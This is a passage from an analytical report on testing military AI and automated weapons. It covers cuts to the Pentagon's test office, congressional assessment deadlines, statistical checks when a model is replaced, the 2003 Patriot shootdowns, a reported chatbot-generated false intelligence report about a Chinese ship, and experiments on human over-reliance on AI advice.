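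Reports differ on the size of the cut because they count different things. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports how many of those posts were filled, and a defence official gave DefenseScoop a total that includes soldiers.

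| What the figure counts | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The second and third rows cannot describe the same day, since 106 civilians are more than 94 people in total. But even the smallest figure means the office lost about half its staff.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but it found that the remaining staff had too much work and had to oversee some programmes outside their expertise. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped a support contract. By February 2026 they were overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying new technology. The staff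 told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests.

In a letter dated 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the House and Senate armed services committees complain that the Pentagon has given no analysis to justify the cuts. They add that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

The test office mainly oversees weapons, and War on the Rocks reports that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office has taken on some of the work of testing language models but has also lost staff. Restoring the test office to its old size would not be enough unless some of the new staff knew how to test these models.

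*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) argues that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system when they don't know its limits. It also warns that a polished demonstration can create false confidence. Schmidt and Guertin both used to run the test office, so they have some reason to defend it. But the department has struggled to move fast even with fewer rules, and the board's power to waive testing rules doesn't relieve a shortage of engineers or computers. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven showcase projects.

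### What Congress requires

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, Congress set deadlines for assessing the department's AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures, by 1 June 2027. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other departmental work, and is tied to an information system whose failure would be serious.

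These deadlines suit a technology that changes slowly. If the department replaces a model every three months, it will have used about eight versions between the January 2026 strategy and the 2028 deadline. The section also does not explicitly require a new assessment when a vendor replaces a model the department has already assessed. The framework has to include time periods for validating models, so it could close this gap by making each validation expire when the model changes.

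Another section of the same act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the operational test office to do its job. A separate section directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI based on their risk, as Lawfare notes.

The 2027 act could deal with replacement more directly. The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions about the use of force. It would also create a framework for deploying new models quickly and a programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases where a system's performance gets materially worse. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

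The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including requirements for validation and testing. None of this was binding by late July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version.

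### How a better average hides new failures

When programmers fix a bug in conventional software, they change particular lines and can check the functions that depend on them. A new language model differs from the old one in most or all of its internal numbers, so any answer may change, including the good ones. Staff may also have worded their instructions to suit the old model, and those instructions may work less well with the new one. Researchers have known about this problem since the early chatbots. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that the later one was worse at some tasks.

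Suppose testers give an old and a new model the same 1,000 tasks. The figures here and in the rest of the section are illustrative.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 140 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82% because the new model fixes 60 tasks and breaks 40. A vendor's benchmark table would show only the two percentages, which would be the same if the new model had fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed 160 and broken 140. Breaking 140 tasks would disrupt a staff's work far more than the other two cases.

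McNemar's test shows whether the improvement could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 tasks on which the models did equally well or badly. If the two models were equally good overall, each of the 100 tasks that changed would be as likely to be a fix as a break, so testers should expect about 50 of each. The statistic measures how far the results are from an even split:

(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0

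If the models were equally good, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. An exact calculation gives 0.057, just above it. The new model is probably better, but the evidence is not strong. Testers who compared 80% with 82% as if the models had done different tasks would get a probability of about 0.25, which is even weaker evidence.

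The test treats every task as equally important. If most of the 60 fixes are better-formatted tables and five of the 40 breaks are wrong map coordinates, the new model could be more accurate overall but more dangerous. Running the test on the coordinate tasks alone may not help, because there are too few of them. Suppose there are 50, and the new model breaks six and fixes one. The exact p-value is 0.125, which a careless tester would report as "no significant change".

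Someone therefore has to read the 40 failures one by one, to see whether each mistake matters and whether several have a common cause, such as a new tendency to round numbers. Some of the 40 may be correct answers in an unexpected format, or errors in the answer key. The 40 deserve more attention than the 140 tasks that neither model can do. Staff may have learned to double-check the model's work on those 140, but they aren't used to checking the 40 tasks that worked last week.

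### What a 30-day test could contain

Thirty days is enough for a useful test if testers do most of the preparation before the vendor releases the model. They need a fixed set of private tasks taken from the staff's real work, answers that experts have agreed on, and the old model's results on the same tasks. As in the swap test, they should run the tasks with the staff's own instructions, documents and tools.

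| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Before release | Build the task set, choose the critical tasks and test the old model |
| Days 1–5 | Install the new model on a separate network and run every task several times |
| Days 6–12 | Read every task that the new model has broken |
| Days 13–18 | Run the critical tasks many more times, in different wordings |
| Days 19–27 | Let a small group of staff use the new model while the rest keep the old one |
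| Days 28–30 | Rehearse the return to the old model and decide |

The tasks are hard to keep private when the vendor runs the model on its own computers, because every test question passes through them. The department can avoid this problem by testing on a government network whose records the vendor can't read. Testers should also add new tasks as the staff's work changes, and run both models on each one so the comparison stays fair.

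Inconsistent answers can look like fixes and breaks. Suppose a model gets 100 of the tasks right only half the time. If testers run it twice, it will seem to fix about 25 of them and break about 25, even though nothing has changed. They can avoid most of these false breaks by running each task five times per model, and counting it as broken only if the old model succeeded at least four times and the new one at most once. An unchanged task of this kind will then look broken with a probability of

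(6/32) × (6/32) ≈ 3.5%

so there will be three or four false breaks instead of 25. This rule would miss a task that the new model gets right three times out of five, which may be acceptable for a routine summary but not for a target's coordinates.

Critical tasks, those on which a failure could kill someone or ruin an operation, need more runs. One example is finding the one protected site in a long list of targets. A model that fails such a task 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. If a model passes 60 in a row, testers can put its failure rate on that task, in that wording, below about 5%.

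The new model should do no worse than the old one on any critical task, but a rule that allows no failures would be impractical. Running 50 critical tasks 60 times each gives 3,000 answers, and a model that fails once in 1,000 answers on average has just a 5% chance of getting them all right. Testers should instead set a maximum failure rate for each task in advance and read every failure. If the new model exceeds the limit on one kind of task, the department can keep the old model for that work and use the new one for everything else.

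If two officers each spend half an hour reading each of the 40 broken tasks, the work takes only 40 hours in total. But with a new model every 11 days, the department would need people to do this full-time, or it would have to skip some releases.

Finally, the department needs to be able to restore the old model quickly. Suppose a staff gives the model 1,000 tasks a day, and the new version fails 40 that the old one handled. If restoring the old model takes two weeks, the staff will have 560 of these failures in the meantime, compared with a handful if it takes two hours. The old model has to stay installed, along with the instructions that staff wrote for it, and the vendor has to keep supporting it. Trump's memorandum gives the department some leverage, since it directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify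 it without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a contract could also forbid the vendor to replace a model without notice.

If 30 days is too short for testing, the department can ask vendors for the model earlier. Under the strategy, the 30 days start at public release, so testers who received a model a month before its launch would have twice as long to test it, and the department could still meet the deadline.

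## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the false ship report of 2026

Even a well-tested system will sometimes be wrong, and its users have to notice when it is. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three men after the software reported enemy missiles that did not exist. In 2026, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Both were failures of human-machine interaction, although officials caught the second error in time.

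### The Tornado

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies each one by its flight path and other signs. The battery also sends a radio challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It appeared on a Patriot battery's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew challenged it and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says they had about one minute to decide. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen.

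Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile; the system did not learn them. They made the criteria broad enough to fit the many types of missile available worldwide, and a descending Tornado also fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The inquiry suspected a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have helped if a power failure had disabled both modes.

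The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

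### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed.

Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so an order to bring the launchers from standby to ready would also let the system fire.

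In April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, but the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

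An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and attributes it to hindsight. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. The officer had either forgotten which mode the batteries were in or never known. Commanders had introduced the new procedure in the middle of a 30-day war, with little time to rehearse it.

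### What Patriot's tests had asked of the crew

Patriot had been in service since 1984 and had fought in the 1991 Gulf War, so it would have counted as TRL 9. Its newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had passed 11 development tests, nine of them against aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, according to FlightGlobal. It then had failures in its first operational tests, and the Army planned more trials to check the fixes.

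In the war, Patriot succeeded at the task those tests had measured. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Batteries also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes.

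A flight test typically asks a crew to shoot down a target missile. The Pentagon test office's report on Patriot for the 2005 fiscal year, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, describes five such firings, three of which hit their targets. This kind of test can measure a miss rate but not a false-alarm rate, because the range contains nothing the crew should spare. A crew that fired at everything on the screen would not be penalized. Two years after the shootdowns, the office was still asking for simulators that could load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

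In Iraq, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that had seen only correct warnings in training would have had little reason to expect this.

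The Army did not act on warnings from some tests and exercises. The Defense Science Board says IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that operational tests after the 1991 war had produced some of the same kinds of incidents. He had described the dangers of automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. Better trials would have prevented the shootdowns only if a bad result had obliged someone to change the system or how crews used it.

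The inquiry calls the Tornado battery's crew fully trained, while Hawley says that Patriot training was too short and that the Army treated success in rote drills as proof of readiness. Both can be right, because the crew had met the Army's standard, but their training, according to the inquiry, had not focused on identifying false alarms.

### Whether more human control would help

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over when it is wrong. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A long run of correct answers makes operators less likely to check, and operators who do less themselves take longer to understand what has gone wrong.

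An army can't simply turn the automation off, because, as Hawley and the board both accept, crews need it against a heavy missile attack, when there are too many targets for people to handle individually. Hawley mainly objects that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. The F/A-18 shootdown partly supports this, since the commanders' second look was an improvised addition to a system designed to fire by itself.

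The Army later added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The Navy has since had a similar accident with a different air-defence system. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets returning from strikes in Yemen after mistaking them for cruise missiles, Task & Purpose reports. It destroyed one of the jets, whose crew ejected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the Navy's inquiry found that almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. Having more time evidently does not prevent such errors unless someone uses it to question what the screen shows.

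### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating through the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The report began with intelligence about the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the force. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to treating documents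 in this format as reliable.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

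All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not reply to its questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and that it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Other outlets have mostly retold CNN's account, and nobody appears to have independently confirmed or refuted it.

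The account has gaps that limit what can be learned from it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the error. One source said the incident "almost started a war", and a boarding could have led to a clash, but it is unclear how close the two countries came to fighting.

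### How a written report can hide its source

A Patriot crew has a minute to decide, but people deciding what to do about a ship usually have far longer. The officials who read the ship report probably had time to question it, but its finished form gave them little reason to. Unlike an analyst reading the manifest, they could tell which words were on the manifest and which were guesses only if the report marked the difference.

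Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a ship's manifest lists industrial valves. According to a public web page, uranium enrichment plants use valves of that type, and a speaker on an intercepted call mentions that the buyer wants the delivery kept quiet. A chatbot might combine these into "the ship is carrying valves for an enrichment plant". All three sources are real and may be accurate, but none includes the valves' destination. Many factories use such valves, and a buyer can want secrecy for commercial reasons.

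Using AI a second time can make the claim look stronger. If the first answer said the valves "could be" for enrichment, a model asked to write it up in the terse style of an official report may drop the "could be". The report contains no new evidence, but the reader may assume that someone has confirmed the claim. If other offices then repeat the report without naming it, a commander may see three reports and think there are three sources. People also overstate claims when they retell them. CNN wrote of components of a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline on the story read "nuclear arms on board".

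Analysts misread documents before chatbots existed, and this one might have made the same mistake without AI. The stronger case against AI, as at Minab, is that it speeds up the work without adding checks. Some experienced intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to work faster, according to the Hungarian news site 444. Officials also said there is no single standard for checking what the tools produce. An officer who receives a neatly formatted report may assume the analyst has checked it against the manifest, just as some staff expected Maven to catch outdated records.

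Encouragingly, people caught this error by checking how the report had been made, which a Patriot crew could not do in a minute. But the report had already spread across the military and set an operation in motion, and nobody has explained what made the officials look again. Perhaps boarding a Chinese ship was alarming enough to prompt a check that a less dramatic report would not have received. One success is also weak evidence of how often such errors are caught, because false reports that nobody catches do not become news.

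### A trial with silent friendly aircraft

The Army could have measured the Patriot problem before the war by adding friendly aircraft with failed IFF to its simulations. The expected number of such aircraft shot down is roughly

*N* × *q* × *s* × *r*

where *N* is the number of friendly flights, *q* the share with failed IFF, *s* the share of those that the software classifies as missiles, and *r* the share of those that the crew fires on. Suppose that *q* is 1%, *s* is 2% and *r* is 25%. In 41,000 flights,

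41,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 2

friendly aircraft would be shot down. These percentages are invented, but testers could have estimated the real ones separately.

- To estimate *q*, controllers challenge every aircraft after take-off and count the ones that do not answer. The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended such a check for safety reasons.
- To estimate *s*, engineers replay thousands of recorded friendly flights through the Patriot software with the IFF replies removed. This needs no crew and could have revealed that the missile criteria were too broad.
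- To estimate *r*, testers put crews in a simulator and show them friendly aircraft that the software has classified as missiles.

The crew trial needs the most resources. The silent aircraft should appear once in a long, ordinary shift, because a crew that expects a trick will be unusually careful. If none of 60 crews fired, *r* would probably be below 5%, and the expected number of shootdowns in the example would fall to 0.4 or less. Sixty four-hour shifts would take 240 hours of simulator time. In 2005, the test office recommended that the Army field one or two more simulators.

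Some shifts should include real missiles, because otherwise a crew that never fired would pass. Testers should also run the trial with and without a data link to headquarters, to measure how much the wider air picture helps. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes similar conditions for AI targeting systems, including degraded sensors, poor communications and equipment from many allied countries. It would bar any system that failed from being fielded.

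For every track that the software calls a missile, testers should record

- what the track really was and what the screen showed;
- the system's mode and the state of the launchers;
- which checks the crew attempted, and whether the answers arrived in time;
- when the crew decided, and whether they fired, held fire or tried to stop a launch.

The second and third items help distinguish a careless crew from one that had no way to disagree. If confirming a track with headquarters takes 90 seconds and the crew has only 60, training will not make that check useful.

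The formula leaves out false tracks like the one that led to the F/A-18's loss, because no aircraft was misclassified in that case. Testers can add false tracks to the simulation and occasionally pause it to ask the officer in charge what will happen if he orders the launchers to ready status. A wrong answer would reveal the officer's confusion without anyone having to fire. Testers should repeat the exercise whenever commanders change the procedure, even if the software stays the same.

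### Following an unsupported claim through review

The equivalent trial for AI-written intelligence is to plant a claim that its sources do not support and track it until someone stops it or a commander acts on it. Testers could invent a ship, a manifest and a few intercepts, and give an analyst a chatbot answer that claims more than the documents support. The analyst, the supervisor and the receiving staff would then do their jobs with their usual tools and deadlines.

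| Stage | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | The question, the documents used and the exact wording |
| Analyst's review | Whether the analyst reopened the manifest, and any corrections |
| AI-formatted report | Caveats and source references that disappeared |
| Supervisor's approval | Time spent, sources opened and questions asked |
| Receiving staff | Whether they knew that AI had helped, and whether they asked for confirmation |
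| Planners and commander | The first action taken on the claim, and what prompted any check |

If someone catches the error, testers should also time how long the correction takes to reach everyone who received the report, including the boarding party.

Testers can measure the loss of sourcing separately, with ordinary AI-written reports and no planted errors:

supported share = claims that their cited source supports ÷ all factual claims checked

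Suppose checkers examine 400 claims in 50 reports. They find that 60 claims have no source reference and another 40 cite a source that does not support them. The supported share is 300/400, or 75%. If the share was 85% in the analysts' notes, before AI turned the notes into reports, the formatting step has weakened the sourcing. Checkers should also score some reports that analysts wrote without AI, because those will contain unsupported claims too.

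Checkers should score each report's main conclusion separately, by asking whether the sources together support it. In the valve example, the conclusion would fail even though every supporting sentence would pass.

The trial should include some true reports of dangerous cargo, so that a staff cannot do well by delaying everything. Like the propagation test for target records, it should run apart from the live system and without warning. Spreading a few planted claims over several weeks of routine exercises would make them harder to anticipate, but would also make the trial slower and more expensive.

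## Experiments on people working with AI advice

One analyst may miss a planted claim by chance, so researchers give many people similar cases and decide at random when the advice will be wrong. They then measure how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. In experiments on working with AI, people usually do better with AI than alone, but a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone. An armed force can use the same methods to test its crews before it fields a system.

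### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

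People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, because only 25 of the 9,016 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

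People could be right to change an answer, since the advice was often correct. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the comparison group in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, views of AI and other differences. Their 95% intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not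 overlap.

These rates appear to include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. If so, the share of right answers that wrong advice overturned is higher than these rates. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

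### When a team does worse than its best member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

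*g* = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One group of researchers tested people on several tasks with the same screen layout and AI accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues compare two of those tasks.

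| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The other experiments followed the same pattern. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the team beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the team fell short of it by an average of 0.54. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision, so people who were worse than the AI could still overrule it. The shortfall is a problem for armed forces because they have the most reason to buy AI for tasks that it does better than people.

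Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, such as chatbots, and draw on 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a random team result would beat a random result from that better performer about 40% of the time.

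The second finding rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews are also slightly biased against teams, because they chose the better performer after seeing the results, and a performer chosen that way has often benefited a little from luck. Still, the two reviews reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies, which makes it more credible.

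Dividing a task between the person and the AI may help. Teams in the 2026 analysis did better when each handled different parts, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which operators tried planning software. The participants included serving personnel, so the trials were closer to military work than most laboratory experiments.

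In the second trial, in July, the task was to choose a weapon for a target. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said its plans were not always viable, and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

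Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third trial, in September, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human operators' plans. The operators typically took about 19 minutes.

The scoring matters a great deal because there is no single right plan for protecting a drifting warship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the evaluation to the Air Force itself. Neither account names the scorers, gives the number of plans or says whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. An officer who knows whether a person or software wrote a plan may judge it differently. The Air Force could have avoided this by putting all the plans in the same format and having two outside officers score them separately.

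Col. John Ohlund, who led the trials, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. He had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. The developers of the best tool had also cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand so that their software could read it. The 97% comes from one of at least six tools, and the accounts do not include the others' scores.

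The comparison also leaves out how well operators used the software's plans. To measure that, testers would have to count the invalid plans that operators stopped and the valid ones they spoiled. Tests with weaker tools would be especially useful, since a tool that is right 97% of the time gives operators few mistakes to catch.

The Air Force has continued these experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that a related trial also produced faster decisions. Faster decisions are valuable, but operators would also decide faster if they stopped checking the AI's advice.

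### Scoring a planted-error trial

The aircraft experiments were in effect planted-error trials, and testers can adapt the design to a system that an armed force is about to field.

1. They collect cases from the crew's real work and establish the right answers independently.
2. They choose at random which cases will get wrong advice, and copy the kinds of mistake the system really makes, since absurd mistakes are too easy to catch.
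3. They present right and wrong advice in the same form, and tell users only what they would know about the system in service.
4. They include some cases in which the system should raise an alarm but stays silent.
5. They record whether the user accepts the advice, the final answer, the time taken and any other sources the user consults.
6. They give the same cases, without advice, to a comparable group of users.

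The silent cases would reveal false expectations like those of the staff who thought Maven would flag old records. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the West Point experiment could not measure such failures because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

In both aircraft experiments, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. This shows which answers the advice changed, but people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than a crew that sees the software's label first. Testers should show the advice when the real system would, and compare the results with those of the unaided group.

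In this illustration, the AI is right on 160 of 200 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the advice | 150 | 28 |
| User rejects the advice | 10 | 12 |

Two rates summarise the users' behaviour:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = 28/40 = 70%

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 10/160 ≈ 6%

Relying too little on a system can be as deadly as relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

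When the only options are friend and enemy, rejecting a wrong answer corrects it, and rejecting a right answer produces a wrong one. The team is therefore right on 150 + 12 = 162 cases, or 81%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If the unaided group was right 84% of the time, however, these users would have done better without the AI.

Counting the two groups' mistakes separately for right and wrong advice shows why. Because the testers placed the wrong advice at random, unaided users should make about 26 mistakes on the 160 cases with right advice and 6 on the 40 with wrong advice. Aided users make 10 and 28, so the advice prevented about 16 mistakes and caused about 22. To match the unaided group, aided users would have to reject 18 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 12, which would lower over-reliance to 55%.

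A trial of this size can reveal serious over-reliance but cannot reliably detect small differences in accuracy. With 40 wrong answers, the 95% margin on the over-reliance rate is about 14 percentage points, so a measured rate of 70% is clearly high. Testers would need about 2,500 cases with advice and 2,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 81% and 84% accuracy. These numbers assume that answers are independent, so testers also need many operators.

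Testers should report speed as well as accuracy. If unaided users handle 10 cases an hour and users with advice handle 30, the unaided users will get 8.4 right and 1.6 wrong each hour, while those with advice will get 24.3 right and 5.7 wrong. The extra mistakes may be acceptable when sorting supply requests, but not when deciding which aircraft to shoot down.

### Telling right advice from wrong

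Over-reliance can fall for two reasons. Users may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may have become less willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. One common measure of the first ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

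Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If users accept right and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is 0. The better they tell right advice from wrong, the higher *d′* is.

Suppose officers warn the users in the earlier illustration to be more sceptical, then repeat the trial.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
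|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 150 of 160 | 120 of 160 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| *d′* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Team accuracy | 81% | 72.5% |

The warning nearly halves over-reliance, but users are no better at recognising bad advice. They reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and because most of the advice is right, their accuracy falls. An assessor who measured only over-reliance would miss this and call the warning a success.

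Whether the warning was a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The warning stopped users from accepting wrong advice in 13 cases and caused them to reject right advice in 30. Users are better off after the warning if accepting wrong advice does more than 30/13, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A commander should decide how to weigh the two errors before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose whichever weighting makes the system look good.

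Users generally need more information or more skill to raise *d′*. A second sensor, a link to the original document or more practice at recognising aircraft could help, and testers can check whether one of these does by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the users.

### Workload, awareness and trust

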